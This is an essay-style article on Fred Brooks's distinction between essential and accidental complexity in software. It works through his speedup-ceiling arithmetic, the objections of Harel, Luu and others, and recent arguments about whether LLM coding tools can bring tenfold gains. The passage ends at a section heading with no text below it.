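# The moving boundary between essential and accidental complexity

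## Brooks's distinction and the limit he drew from it

In software engineering, essential complexity is the difficulty that comes with the software itself, and accidental complexity is the difficulty that comes from the tools and methods people happen to use to build it. Frederick P. Brooks Jr., a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, drew this distinction in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to argue that better tools could speed up programming only so far. He presented the paper at a computing conference in Dublin, the magazine *Computer* reprinted it, and programmers have argued about it ever since. The terms are still in daily use. O'Reilly's *the mythical agent month*, an essay on AI systems that write code, calls such systems probably the most powerful tool ever created against accidental complexity.

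The silver bullet of the title is the kind that kills werewolves. It stands for something managers wanted that would make software costs fall as fast as hardware costs. Brooks thought the comparison misled them because software progress looked slow only next to that of hardware. Hardware's ratio of performance to price had improved by six orders of magnitude in 30 years, which no other technology had ever done.

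### Essence and accident

Brooks took the words "essence" and "accident" from Aristotle. In *Topics*, Aristotle describes a definition as a phrase that signifies a thing's essence, and an accident as something that can either belong or not belong to the same thing. Sitting is an accident of a person, who can stand up and still be the same person.

Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential ones, which are inherent in its nature, and accidental ones, which accompany its production today but are not inherent in it. In a 1995 chapter, *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*, he explained that "accidental" means incidental, not occurring by chance. Later writers mostly say "complexity" where Brooks says "difficulties". His word is less ambiguous, because he also lists complexity as one of the essential difficulties.

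Brooks defines the essence of a program as a construct of interlocking concepts: data sets, relationships among data items, algorithms, and the calls that invoke functions. This construct stays the same however someone writes it down. In a payroll program, for example, somebody has to decide what happens when an employee's salary changes in the middle of a month. That decision is part of the essence because it is the same whether the program is written in machine code or a modern language. Choosing which processor register holds the running total is accidental, since only a machine-code programmer has to do it.

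Brooks counts testing whether the concepts are right as essential work, and testing whether the code represents them faithfully as accidental work. His distinction is therefore not between thinking and typing, or between design and testing. He believed that the conceptual side was the hard one, and he called syntax errors "fuzz" compared to the conceptual errors in most systems.

He then names four inherent properties of software that make the conceptual side hard.

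Complexity comes first on Brooks's list. A building has thousands of identical bricks, but when two parts of a program are alike, the programmer merges them into one subroutine. A larger program therefore has more different parts, and since the parts interact, complexity grows faster than size. Nobody can then enumerate all the states a large program can get into, and some of the states nobody foresaw become security holes. Physicists get around complexity by studying simplified models, which works when the details left out don't matter, but in software the details are what has to be built.

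Conformity is the need for software to fit what other people have already built. A new payroll program has to produce files in whatever format the tax office accepts, however odd. Brooks calls this complexity arbitrary but counts it as essential, because redesigning the software alone cannot remove it. So "essential" in his sense does not mean logically necessary, since a different official could have chosen a simpler format.

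Brooks uses "changeability" to mean that people keep changing successful software. Users apply it to cases it was not made for, and it outlives the machine it was written for, so someone has to adapt it to new disks, displays and printers.

Invisibility means that software has no natural picture. An architect and a client can spot a contradiction in a floor plan, but a program has no shape in space. Drawing one produces several overlaid diagrams, such as those for control flow, data flow, dependencies, and the order of events.

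### What the earlier gains had removed

Brooks acknowledged that programming had become much faster. He argued that the three advances that had helped most had each removed an accidental difficulty.

High-level languages let a programmer write in terms of operations, data types and sequences instead of the bits, registers and branches of machine language. Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Registers and branches were never part of the program's conceptual construct, so a language that hides them removes a whole level of difficulty without changing the construct. The gain is limited, because a language can at most supply every concept the programmer already has in mind.

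Time-sharing let many people work at one computer interactively. Before it, programmers submitted work in batches, and by the time the results came back they had forgotten the details of what they were doing. Time-sharing shortened this wait, which had nothing to do with the program itself. The benefit ends at a response time of about 100 milliseconds, below which people don't notice the delay.

Unified programming environments, of which Unix and Interlisp were the first in wide use, gave programs common libraries and file formats, and ways to pass output directly from one program to another. These made it easy to combine programs that could always have worked together in principle.

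The argument depends more on the pattern than on any single case. If the large gains of the past all came from removing accidental complexity, then less of it remains to remove, and the next gains should be smaller.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

To turn this into a limit, Brooks uses what he calls the productivity equation:

$$\text{time of task} = \sum_i (\text{frequency})_i \times (\text{time})_i$$

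Each $i$ is one kind of step in the work. The total time for the job is the sum, over all kinds of step, of how often the step occurs multiplied by how long it takes each time. A tool that shortens some steps leaves the time spent on the others unchanged.

Now sort the steps into accidental and essential ones, and let $a$ be the accidental share, the fraction of total working time that goes to accidental difficulties. If perfect tools cut all accidental work to zero, a job of length $T$ still takes $(1-a)T$. The largest possible speedup is therefore

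$$\frac{T}{(1-a)T} = \frac{1}{1-a}.$$

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are accidental. Perfect tools leave 40 hours, and the ceiling on speedup is 100/40, or 2.5 times. For a tenfold gain only 10 hours may remain, so 90 of the 100 must have been accidental. This is the source of Brooks's nine-tenths: unless more than nine-tenths of all effort is accidental, he says, shrinking it to nothing will not give an order of magnitude. (At exactly nine-tenths the formula gives exactly ten, but only with tools that take no time at all.)

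| Accidental hours in 100 | Hours left with perfect tools | Ceiling on speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 2 |
| 60 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 95 | 5 | 20 |

Real tools fall short of the ceiling. A tool that makes the 60 accidental hours go ten times faster reduces them to 6, for a total of 46 hours and a speedup of about 2.2. The table also shows that the ceiling is more sensitive to the estimate of $a$ when $a$ is high. It rises from 2 to 2.5 between 50 and 60 accidental hours, but from 10 to 20 between 90 and 95.

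In *Against essential and accidental complexity*, the programmer Dan Luu (2020) identifies this as an application of Amdahl's law, the rule in computer design that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the time. The arithmetic is correct, so only the value of $a$ and the choice of which hours to count as essential or accidental are open to dispute.

Brooks's remarks on time-sharing show that hours are harder to sort into essential and accidental than his formula suggests. He says that slow turnaround weakened the programmer's grasp of the whole system. If so, some of the thinking took longer only because the machine was slow. The formula still works if those extra hours count as accidental, but then the accidental share can't be calculated from a timesheet, which records how long people spent thinking but not how long they would have needed with better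 tools.

### Three claims in one paper

Later disputes tend to run together three things that Brooks said in 1986.

One of Brooks's claims is a forecast that no single development, in technology or management, will bring even a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. But he expected that a disciplined effort to exploit all the innovations under way together would bring a tenfold gain. Luu objects that the forecast is meaningless as stated because nobody can say what counts as one development.

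Another is an estimate of the accidental share. Brooks believed the conceptual parts of the work already took most of the time. If "most" means more than half, $a$ is below one half and the ceiling is below 2 for all tools combined, with no ten-year limit. Luu reads the paper this way. This estimate is a far stronger claim than the forecast, and Brooks offers no measurement for it, only "as I believe".

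Brooks also assessed the candidate tools of the day, from the programming language Ada to artificial intelligence and faster workstations, and expected none of them to be the silver bullet.

Brooks's estimate, his forecast and his judgments of particular tools can each be wrong without the others being wrong. If the accidental share in 1986 was 95 percent, the estimate was badly wrong, but the forecast could still come true if no single tool removed more than a small part of that share. Brooks could also have underestimated a tool that raised productivity by a third, but that mistake would not make the estimate or the forecast wrong.

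The estimate is consistent with the hope of a tenfold gain from everything together only if the essential work itself can shrink. If more than 50 of 100 hours are essential, getting the total down to 10 means reducing the essential work at least fivefold. Brooks did think people could reduce it. He recommended buying software instead of building it, prototyping to discover what the client wants, growing a system piece by piece, and training great designers. He denied that tools for *expressing* a design could reduce it enough.

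### What training a neural network involves

Machine learning is a good test of the distinction because it has several tasks that experts once did by judgment and that people have since mechanized, meaning that a procedure now does them without a person's judgment at each step. Describing these tasks requires a few terms. A neural network is a formula that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of an animal. Training means adjusting the many numbers in the formula, called parameters, until the outputs are good. A program runs the network on examples with known answers and computes the error, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from those answers. It then needs the gradient, a list of numbers that describe how the error changes as each parameter changes. The program uses the gradient to move every parameter a little in the direction that lowers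 the error, and repeats the process many times. Hyperparameters are settings that must be in place before training starts and do not come from the data. The best known is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The architecture is the arrangement of layers and operations that makes up the network.

The smallest possible network has one parameter, $w$, and its output is $w$ times the input. Suppose the input is 2, the right answer is 6, and $w$ starts at 1. The output is then 2, and the error, measured as the squared difference, is 16. Calculus gives a gradient of −16, so raising $w$ lowers the error. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w$ rises by 1.6 to 2.6, the output becomes 5.2, and the error drops to 0.64. With a learning rate of 0.3, $w$ rises to 5.8, the output overshoots to 11.6, and the error rises to about 31. The gradient was correct both times. Someone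 had to work out the gradient, choose the learning rate, and decide that the network should be a single multiplication.

### The objection that the line moves

All of those jobs once counted as skilled work. Software now routinely derives gradients, and automatic searches do some of the tuning and design. Brooks's wording does not settle whether such jobs were essential or accidental before they were automated. He counts algorithms as part of the essence, and an architecture looks very much like part of an algorithm. Critics of the distinction conclude from cases like these that people call a difficulty essential until a tool can deal with it, and accidental afterwards.

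Brooks quotes David Parnas, a fellow software engineer, on the definition of artificial intelligence as the use of computers for problems that previously took human intelligence. Parnas complained that this definition has "a sliding meaning", since people stop calling a program intelligent once they understand how it works. Brooks agreed completely, but he did not ask whether the meaning of "essential" might slide in the same way.

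*When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026), an experience report on AI-assisted software engineering, holds that generating code drives accidental complexity toward zero and leaves the essential to the engineer's judgment. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) also treats the implementation work that AI automates as accidental, and leaves understanding the problem, defining requirements, choosing the architecture and validating the software largely to people. *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering* (2026) is more cautious about what AI removes (boilerplate, translation, scaffolding, documentation, some debugging) and lists designing abstractions and negotiating tradeoffs among the work that remains. Yet a tool that turns a short request into a working program chooses algorithms and data structures, both of which Brooks counted as essential. Either such tools already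 do some essential work, or "essential" has come to mean whatever work they leave to people.

Whether the distinction can predict anything depends on which of those readings we choose. If people can sort tasks into essential and accidental before a tool for them exists, using a test that doesn't mention tools, the ceiling is a real limit that events could prove wrong. If they can sort them only afterwards, no result can count against it. Suppose a new tool takes over 30 of the 40 hours that everyone in the worked example had counted as essential. Someone sorting the tasks afterwards would conclude that the accidental share had been 90 percent all along and that the ceiling had been a tenfold gain.

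## The view that the problem fixes the line

Someone who believes in the distinction can still accept that last conclusion, because it means only that everyone had miscounted the hours. On this view, the problem determines which difficulties are essential. New tools remove accidental difficulties and sometimes reveal that people had misclassified a task, but they never turn an essential difficulty into an accidental one.

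Mark Seemann (2020), in *How does software development relate to reality?*, writes the idea as $c = E + a$, where $c$ is the total complexity of a piece of software, $E$ is the essential complexity and $a$ is the accidental complexity (an amount, not the share of working time in the ceiling formula). The capital letter marks $E$ as a constant. Better tools can lower $a$, but $c$ cannot fall below $E$.

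*Let's talk about LLMs* (James Bennett, 2026) uses the stock example of memory management. Some programming languages make the programmer reserve memory for data, keep track of it and release it afterwards, while others do this automatically. A programmer who had only used the manual kind might well have thought this bookkeeping was an essential part of writing a payroll program. The automatic languages show that it never was, even before they existed.

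### Brooks's defence in 1995

Brooks (1995) answered nine years of rebuttals in the "Refired" chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month*. Brad Cox, who wanted programmers to assemble software from interchangeable components, had read him as blaming the difficulties on the way programmers work. Brooks replied that the essential difficulties lie in the conceptual complexity of the functions people want built "at any time, by any method".

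The computer scientist David Harel objected to the sharp separation of essence from accident, partly by imagining that Brooks's paper had been written in 1952. Brooks answered that the separation was central to his argument, and called it "a sure guide as to what kinds of attacks to make". If it can guide future research, someone deciding what to fund should be able to ask what kind of difficulty a proposed tool addresses, and expect little from one that only makes designs easier to express.

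Cox and others also took Brooks to mean that nobody could do anything about the essential difficulties, and Luu still reads him that way. Brooks said he never meant this, and that the troubles these difficulties cause can be "ameliorated". Programmers can add complexity in layers, for example, or reuse parts that other people wrote without facing the complexity inside them. The consultant Lars Södahl had written to Brooks that most of the complexity he met came from badly run organisations, and that a program that faithfully models such an organisation only preserves the mess.

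So an essential difficulty can get cheaper, and the ceiling on speedup applies only while it doesn't.

Steve Lukasik of Northrop, who had trained as a physicist, wrote that it was up to Brooks to explain why the essential part of software would always resist tools. The disorder of molecules had also looked hopeless, he argued, until the kinetic theory of gases brought it under a few laws. Brooks replied that the details of a program must "each be specified exactly", by a general rule or one at a time, "but not just statistically". The gas laws, by contrast, give the pressure in a tank without locating a single molecule. Brooks thought it very unlikely that the uncoordinated work of many minds would be coherent enough for general rules to describe it exactly.

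That is the best reason in the chapter for expecting the line to stay where it is, because it depends on where the details come from, not on what current tools can do. But it is only a sketch. Brooks admitted that he had not done the deeper analysis Lukasik asked for, and that a theory to measure the information in a program's structure was "quite beyond me".

### Essences that people discover

People have often been wrong about which tasks were essential, and critics take this as evidence that the line moves. Defenders can reply with a distinction from Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of philosophy lectures from January 1970. Kripke separated two questions that philosophers tended to treat as one: whether something could have been otherwise, and whether people can know it without investigating. He said, "One might very well discover essence empirically."

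One of his examples was a wooden table in the lecture room. His audience could conceivably have found out that it was really made of ice from the Thames. But if it is wood, as it seems to be, then a table of ice in the same spot would have been a different table that looked like this one. Being wood is therefore essential to this table, though nobody could establish that by reflection alone.

Kripke treated scientific identifications, such as water being H2O or gold being the element with atomic number 79, in the same way. Hilary Putnam, in a passage that the philosopher Nathan Salmon quotes, agreed about water. He said that people can imagine evidence that water isn't H2O, but given that it is, it could not have been anything else.

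For centuries educated people thought water was an element. When chemists split it into hydrogen and oxygen, they concluded that those people had been wrong, not that water had changed. The defender makes the same argument about programming. If experts once thought that choosing registers was inseparable from writing a program, and compilers (programs that translate a high-level language into machine code) then took over that job, the experts were wrong about programming.

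This answers the critics' inference but doesn't prove the view, because a record of errors is equally compatible with there being no fixed essence. The analogy is also imperfect. Chemists can analyse a sample of water and either confirm or refute a claim about what it is made of. In software, a working tool can show that a task was accidental, but no number of failed tools can show that a task is essential, because the next one might succeed. Kripke was also talking about properties a thing could not have lacked, whereas the tax office's file format, which Brooks counts as essential, could easily have been different.

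### Whether anything could count against the view

Suppose a defender of this view names five tasks as essential, and ten years later tools perform three of them. The defender reclassifies those three as accidental and says that the other two are the real essence, leaving the view unchanged. The claimed ceiling on gains from better tools can survive any surprise in the same way. If the only way to show that a task is accidental is to mechanize it, no failed forecast can count against the view, so the view doesn't forecast anything.

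Brooks answered the charge of gloom by comparing his argument to Einstein's statement that nothing can travel faster than light. The comparison works against him, because a physicist can measure a speed without first deciding whether the limit is true, and if something did go faster, nobody could defend the limit by reclassifying the measurement.

In *Reasoning About Complexity*, Teodorescu (2023), an admirer of Brooks, counts the primacy of essential complexity among the few fundamental ideas in software engineering. But he calls it "a metaphysical statement", which people can argue for but cannot prove, and adds that no empirical data exist for distinguishing essential from accidental complexity.

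Brooks thought part of his case was open to evidence. He called the accidental share "a question of fact" that measurement could in principle settle, though he had only an opinion to offer. He also said that an independent user's report of a tenfold improvement from some tool would most readily convince him that a silver bullet had arrived. So evidence could refute both his estimate and his forecast. But a tenfold gain would not refute the distinction between essential and accidental work, and nobody can measure the accidental share without first sorting hours into the two kinds. A defender of this view needs a rule for sorting them that people can apply before the tool exists.

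### Marks that do not depend on tools

Deciding what to build is the best candidate for essential complexity. Brooks called it the hardest single part of building a software system, and his reasons don't depend on the tools of 1986. He argued that clients do not know what they want and usually don't know which questions they have to answer. He also thought it impossible for them to specify a modern system completely and correctly before trying some versions of it.

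If the owner of the payroll program asks only that it "handle" raises in the middle of a month, the program could split the month by calendar days or by working days, or hold the raise until the next month. All three satisfy the request. A tool can rely on a guess, follow custom or prompt the owner to choose, but it cannot derive the owner's choice from the request alone. The test, which anyone can apply in advance, is whether the client has already supplied the information that settles the choice.

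Brooks makes a similar point about program verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Even a perfect proof doesn't show that the specification is right, and he says that much of the essence of building a program is "the debugging of the specification". He divides errors the same way, into conceptual ones, such as forgetting an exceptional case, and representational ones, such as a pointer to the wrong place in memory.

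A defender who commits to this test would have to give up the view if a tool reliably gave clients the systems they wanted from one vague sentence, with no questions or rounds of correction.

But much less is essential under the test than Brooks claimed. He included algorithms, yet once a client has said what counts as a correct result, choosing an algorithm often requires nothing more from the client. His 1986 paper describes programs that generated sorting routines, and systems for differential equations that took a direct statement of the problem, picked a method from a library and wrote the program. He explained that they worked because a few parameters described each problem, many methods of solution were known, and analysis had produced explicit rules for choosing among them. Those conditions are a better guide to what people can mechanize than the words "essential" and "accidental",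 and where they hold, a machine can do work that he listed as essential.

The 1995 chapter makes the boundary harder to find. In it, Brooks defines the accidental part as the "implementation process". Three pages later he says that much of a program's complexity comes from "the implementation itself", and gives data structures and algorithms as examples. Perhaps he meant two different things by "implementation", but the chapter doesn't make clear whether choosing an algorithm is essential or accidental.

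The choice affects the ceiling on how much productivity could rise if all accidental work were removed. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 20 spent on deciding what to build and correcting the specification, 30 on choosing data structures and algorithms, and 50 on writing and checking code. By Brooks's 1986 definition, 50 hours are essential, so the ceiling is a factor of 2. If only the 20 hours that pass the test are essential, the ceiling is a factor of 5. The defender can have a firm, testable line, but only by counting less of the work as essential.

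### The view applied to language models

Bennett's April 2026 essay applies the argument to large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that now write much code. Bennett, who builds database-backed web applications for a living, argues from two premises that he calls empirical: the distinction between essential and accidental complexity is real, and accidental complexity now accounts for less than nine-tenths of the effort. By Brooks's arithmetic, the second premise rules out a tenfold gain. Bennett suspects the true share is far lower, and he would be surprised if even a doubling were still available in many mature kinds of programming.

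He also uses an older rule of thumb from Brooks, who gave a third of a schedule to design, a sixth to coding, and a quarter each to testing the components and testing the whole system. A tool that eliminates coding time and nothing else leaves five-sixths of the schedule, a gain of only 1.2 times. One that also did all the testing would leave only the design third, a gain of 3 times. With these proportions, a tenfold gain would require design to take less time too.

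Bennett concludes that accepting Brooks commits him "on theoretical grounds" to believing that LLMs cannot bring a tenfold improvement. The phrase makes the argument sound stronger than it is, because the conclusion is no more certain than its two premises. He defends the distinction by saying that most programmers believe in it, at least implicitly, which is weak support, especially if Teodorescu is right that no data bear on it. He judges the accidental share mainly from his own work, most of which is finding out what people want, writing specifications, testing prototypes and reviewing. He also checks the conclusion against industry reports on software delivery.

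He says a true silver bullet would have to reduce the essential difficulty. It would therefore make much of the skill of today's LLM users obsolete, because that skill consists largely of specifying and designing software. He also says he would have been wrong about the accidental share if tenfold gains arrived while people still had to do all of that work.

Bennett's arithmetic leaves out that a tool that only writes code can still shorten the essential work. Graham Lee, who also accepts Brooks's distinction, points to this gap in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*. He agrees that a problem's essential complexity has nothing to do with the language model someone uses on it. A request to predict next week's weather hides many questions, and none of them is about language models. But Lee also describes what happens when someone types in a vague request. The program does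 the wrong thing, the user realises what the request left out, and the next attempt comes closer. A round of this can take far less time than the two weeks he allows for building a prototype and going back to the customer. Brooks classed rapid prototyping as an attack on the essence, so the time saved here is time saved on essential work.

The Next Web's *Complexity is the ceiling* argues that the lasting burden is understanding a system and changing it without breaking it. Faster generation adds to this burden, it argues, because both the model and the engineer have more code to understand. This is a serious argument about the burden, but it doesn't show where the line between essential and accidental complexity falls. The article attributes part of the burden to poorly structured code that models leave behind, which it calls accidental complexity. It also says that tools leave the essential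 "untouched", a stronger claim than Brooks made in 1995.

Wes McKinney argues in *the mythical agent month* that working out what to build was hard long before LLMs, and writes, "I don't see how a flawless coding agent changes that." His argument doesn't depend on the faults of present systems, though he reports plenty, including agents that struggle with the bloated code they have generated, and he would hesitate to bet on whether the present state is a ceiling or a plateau. A flawless agent would remove every accidental difficulty, so whatever difficulty remains must be essential. But the only difficulty left is deciding what to build, and the argument works only if the agent leaves that decision to people. McKinney wonders whether having good ideas will still matter once agents begin to have better ones.

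## The view that the line follows the tools of the day

On the tool-relative view, people call a difficulty essential when no tool they know of can deal with it, so the label changes as the tools do. Someone who holds this view can agree that today's tools leave people to decide what to build, but doubt that this will always be true. Dan Luu argues this way in *Against essential and accidental complexity*. He writes that Brooks used "conceptual complexity" to mean the complexity of using the building blocks he knew in 1986 on the problems he would have thought of as programming. An assembly-language programmer in 1955 pictured the work differently, and Luu sees no reason to treat either picture as fundamental.

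### Brooks's essay moved back to 1952

David Harel had made the case much earlier, in "Biting the Silver Bullet". The Weizmann Institute's *Publications* page for Harel lists it as a cover feature of *Computer* in 1992, five years after the magazine reprinted Brooks's essay. Brooks considered it the most careful published analysis of his essay and quoted it at length.

Harel asks the reader to imagine that "No Silver Bullet" had appeared in 1952 with the same claims. Programmers then, he says, worked alone on limited algorithmic tasks rather than on large systems, and their programs would come to 100 or 200 lines in a modern language. With the technology and methods of the day, these tasks were "similarly formidable", and errors and missed deadlines were widespread. Over the next 25 years, the trouble with such programs shrank by an order of magnitude. An author who claimed in 1952 that most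 of the remaining difficulty was inherent would therefore have been wrong about those programs. Harel takes this as a reason not to try to separate essential from accidental difficulty at all.

Brooks replied that nobody could have written that essay in 1952. "No Silver Bullet" starts from the claim that accidental difficulties grossly dominated programming in the 1950s and no longer do. He could hardly imagine anyone in 1952 denying that these difficulties caused a major part of the effort. His reply is fair as far as the arithmetic goes. Someone who knew in 1952 that 95 percent of the work was accidental would have put the maximum possible gain at twentyfold, and a tenfold gain would have been within that limit.

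Programmers in 1952 had already recognised at least some accidental difficulties. Brooks lists the tools in routine use at the time, including assemblers, which let a programmer write short names instead of numeric codes, and loaders, which worked out where in memory a program should sit. People built these tools because they saw that work as a chore a machine could do. It is harder to believe that they recognised the rest. To see the hours lost to slow turnaround as removable, for instance, someone in 1952 had to imagine many people sharing one computer at once. Brooks could say in 1986 that accidents had dominated the 1950s because he had seen what later tools removed, but someone in the position Harel's experiment describes would not have that knowledge.

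Brooks also said that Harel had the history wrong. In 1952 a Univac computer was processing the 1950 census with a complex program that about eight programmers had developed, and other machines were calculating neutron diffusion and missile performance. By 1955 people were building business programs that took 50 to 100 man-years. By 1956 General Electric was running a payroll system of more than 80,000 words in Louisville, and by 1957 the SAGE air defence system, with 75,000 instructions, was running at 30 sites.

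Most of the large programs on this list date from after 1952. According to an introductory note to Benington's *Production of Large Computer Programs*, a paper about SAGE, the engineers' earlier successes had been with programs "small enough for an individual to understand fully", and those successes misled them when SAGE grew beyond what one person could grasp. This partly supports Harel. Edsger Dijkstra's lecture *The Humble Programmer* explains that early programmers expected little of their work to have lasting value, because each machine was unique and would soon be obsolete. Programmers who thought this way had little reason to ask which of their difficulties would outlive the machine.

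If Brooks is right about the size of early programs, a tenfold gain on small ones is weaker evidence about software as a whole, which limits what Harel can claim about productivity. The distinction between essential and accidental complexity remains in doubt, though, because large programs could just as easily have contained difficulties that people thought were inherent but later overcame.

In the passage that Brooks quotes, Harel describes the difficulty of early programs but names nobody who thought it was permanent, so the argument lacks a supporting example. Luu comes a little closer to providing one. He has worked, this century, with people who told him that assembly language is basically as productive as any high-level language, and he says that such people tend to write assembly or microcode all day. This is anecdotal, and a defender of the fixed line will say that those people are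 wrong, but it does show that skilled people can mistake the limits of their own tools for limits of programming itself.

Harel also reported that good visual notations improved more than the accidental side of engineers' work, since "the quality and expedition of their very thinking" improved too. Brooks had said that tools for expressing designs, which include notations, could bring no large gain, but he came close to accepting Harel's argument. He shared Harel's enthusiasm for diagrams as aids to thought and agreed that modelling addresses the essence. He had also written in 1975, and repeated in 1995, that "representation is the essence of programming", by which he meant the choice of how to lay out data. If a better notation makes the thinking itself faster, a tool can exceed Brooks's limit on gains without any task moving between the essential and accidental categories.

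### Two terms that slid

Brooks's essay contains a model for the tool-relative view in the two definitions of artificial intelligence he borrowed from David Parnas, which Graham Lee sets out in *Essence and accident in language model-assisted coding*. AI-1 is the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is the use of a particular set of techniques, heuristic or rule-based programming. Parnas complained that the meaning of AI-1 slides, because every success removes a problem from the class. The meaning of AI-2 is fixed, so a rule-based program from 1986 still counts as AI-2 even if it looks ordinary now.

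Parnas considered "automatic programming", the generation of a program from a statement of the problem, only a flattering name for programming in a higher-level language than the programmer yet had. He described that language as one not "presently available", so what counts as automatic programming depends on when the term is used. Once the higher-level language arrives, using it is just called programming, and people apply the old name to using languages at the next level up.

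"Essential" would slide in the same way if it meant "still requiring human thought". But Brooks defines it without that condition or the word "previously", and he lists particular things that make up the essence, such as algorithms, much as AI-2 is defined by particular techniques. The meaning slides only if people remove algorithms from that list once machines can choose them. The parallel with Parnas is therefore suggestive but not conclusive.

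### Problems that nobody attempts

Luu's main objection is to the idea of a bound on future gains. He argues that to state one correctly, a person would have to think of problems that nobody would reasonably attempt with the tools of the day, because the accidental work is too great.

Suppose one possible job involves 40 hours of essential work and 60 of accidental work, and another involves 1 hour of essential work and 999 of accidental work. People do the 100-hour job, but nobody does the 1,000-hour one, and most people never think of it. A careful survey of working programmers therefore finds an accidental share of 60 percent, which implies a maximum speedup of 2.5 times. Now a set of tools makes all accidental work a hundred times faster. The familiar job drops to 40.6 hours, a speedup of just under 2.5 times. The other job drops to about 11 hours, a speedup of about 91 times, and people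 start doing it. The survey was accurate for existing work but missed this larger gain because it included only jobs that were worthwhile with the old tools.

The second job is also still about nine-tenths accidental after that improvement. Brooks expected the next gains to be smaller because the earlier ones had removed much of the accidental difficulty. But in a job like this one, tools can remove 99 percent of the accidental difficulty and leave its share of the total nearly as high as before.

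Luu's historical example is Windows 2000, a Microsoft project with about 5,000 people and roughly 30 million lines of code. Their version control system could not handle separate branches of the code, so they copied the whole source tree and merged the copies by hand. On a good day, the entire team could merge 100 changes. Luu thinks better tools and faster machines could easily have made this ten times faster. He also thinks the project would have been practically impossible with the tools and practices of the mid-1980s.

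The speedup formula stops working when older methods could not finish the job at all. Luu considers a team that has to build a distributed database to a stated standard of reliability. He believes most teams using the practices of the 1980s would never finish, so he calls the speedup infinite. It might be better to call it undefined, since there is no original completion time to compare with. Brooks's ceiling compares two ways of finishing the same job, but many of the gains Luu cares about are in jobs that only the newer methods can finish.

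### Languages and libraries

Brooks treated programming languages as tools against accidental difficulty, with their main gains already made, and buying software as an attack on the essence. Luu replies that no sharp line separates the two. A programmer who needs to find patterns in text can get a regular-expression package and avoid keeping all the concepts of a parser in mind. Some languages include such a package in their standard library, and some also include tools for running several tasks at once or an entire web server. Luu argues that if the package reduces essential complexity when someone buys it, it must also do so when it comes with the language.

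One defence is that Brooks had a different kind of purchase in mind. Tyner Blain's *Software Silver Bullet* (2006) explains that Brooks proposed buying software without customizing it and adapting the business to fit. A company that buys a payroll package and adopts its rule for mid-month raises no longer has to devise one, but it has changed what it wants. The programmer with the pattern-matching component still wants the same thing and gets it with less work.

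This lets Brooks distinguish the two purchases, but the component supplies algorithms and data structures, which he counted as essence in 1986. In 1995 he also recommended building from larger parts made by other people to avoid facing "whole layers of complexity". Either those parts reduce the essential work, in which case languages that include them do too and he cannot dismiss languages as tools that only help with expression, or much of what he called essence was accidental. Luu's objection defeats the attempt to draw a boundary between essential and accidental work by sorting products into types, though it doesn't show that every such boundary is arbitrary.

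### Luu's logs and metrics

Luu tests the distinction on two tasks from his own job. One was to collect logs (records of program activity) from other machines and classify their contents. Copying the files in parallel with tolerable error handling took a short script, which he thinks would have taken more than ten times as long to write in 1986. Parsing the logs took a few minutes with a modern language and its libraries, and would probably have taken him more than an hour by hand.

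After that improvement, he says, the task was still almost entirely accidental. If the logs had been in a more uniform format, an ordinary search program would have replaced his parsing code. If the company had sent the same data to its metrics system, which collects measurements of how its software performs, the whole task would have been trivial. He says he spent too little time on the conceptual core to estimate it.

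The other task was to query that kind of measurement data and plot the results. A query used about a year of one processor's time and finished in minutes, because many processors shared the work. Luu calculates that even with a much slower 1986 processor as the baseline, one such query would have needed about ten Cray-2 supercomputers. According to one source he cites, only 27 were ever made. A consumer software company of 1986 would have thought it absurd even to store data on this scale. Luu estimates that writing the query was more than ten times faster than it could have been then, and drawing the plots at least a hundred times faster. Even so, he had to keep over a hundred details in his head for each of the two main tools he used. He finds it unbelievable that more than 1 percent of the complexity was essential.

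These examples show large gains and much remaining nuisance, but not that the line moved. Someone who believes in a fixed line can accept all of Luu's figures and conclude that Brooks greatly underestimated the accidental share. Luu's claim that less than 1 percent of his work was essential also relies on some sense of "essential."

Luu also classifies work differently from Brooks, so the two could report very different shares of accidental work for the same hours. Luu counts an awkward log format as accidental because somebody could have chosen a better one. Brooks put arbitrary formats that come from outside under conformity, one of his four inherent difficulties. If the software in question is Luu's parsing program, it has to accept the logs as they are, so reading them is essential work by Brooks's rule. If it is the company's whole system, including the programs that write the logs,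 a redesign could remove the problem, and the same work becomes accidental.

### What a moving line does to the ceiling

In the 100-hour project, where 60 hours were accidental, a later tool that takes over 30 of the 40 essential hours raises the ceiling measured from the start from 2.5 to 10. More generally, let $a$ be the accidental share at the start and $r$ the share of the original time that people first called essential and tools later took over. The ceiling then becomes

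$$\frac{1}{1-a-r}.$$

It rises slowly at first, then faster. Moving 10 hours across the line raises it from 2.5 to about 3.3, moving 20 raises it to 5, moving 30 raises it to 10, and moving 35 raises it to 20.

For someone who lived through these changes, the forecast would have been worse than inaccurate, because it would have ruled out a gain that then happened. First the tools remove the 60 accidental hours, and the project takes 40. Everybody classes those 40 hours as essential, so the accidental share is zero and the ceiling is 1, which means no further gain is possible. Then the new tool cuts the project to 10 hours, a fourfold gain.

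The original figure of 2.5 was still a correct upper limit on the gain from tools that did only the work people then counted as accidental. A manager deciding whether to pay for a faster compiler can use a figure like that, but it doesn't apply to a tool that does other work.

A strict version of the tool-relative view weakens the ceiling further. If "essential" means whatever current tools cannot do, then accidental hours are the hours people spend on work that existing tools could already save them. The accidental share measures how far a team has fallen behind the best available tools, and the ceiling is what the team would gain by catching up. That gain may be worth knowing, but it does not limit what future tools could save.

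Harel also objected that Brooks looked only ten years ahead. Brooks answered that an order of magnitude over 40 years is "hardly magical". Luu points out that the formula contains no time limit, so if accidental work is less than nine-tenths of the total, removing it cannot produce a tenfold gain over 40 years any more than over ten. He considers this an absurdity in Brooks's position. The charge is too strong, because Brooks also expected gains from reducing the essential work. But if those gains count, a tenfold improvement does not show whether Brooks was wrong about the limit on gains from removing accidental work or whether the essential work took less effort.

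### Why the freed hours disappear

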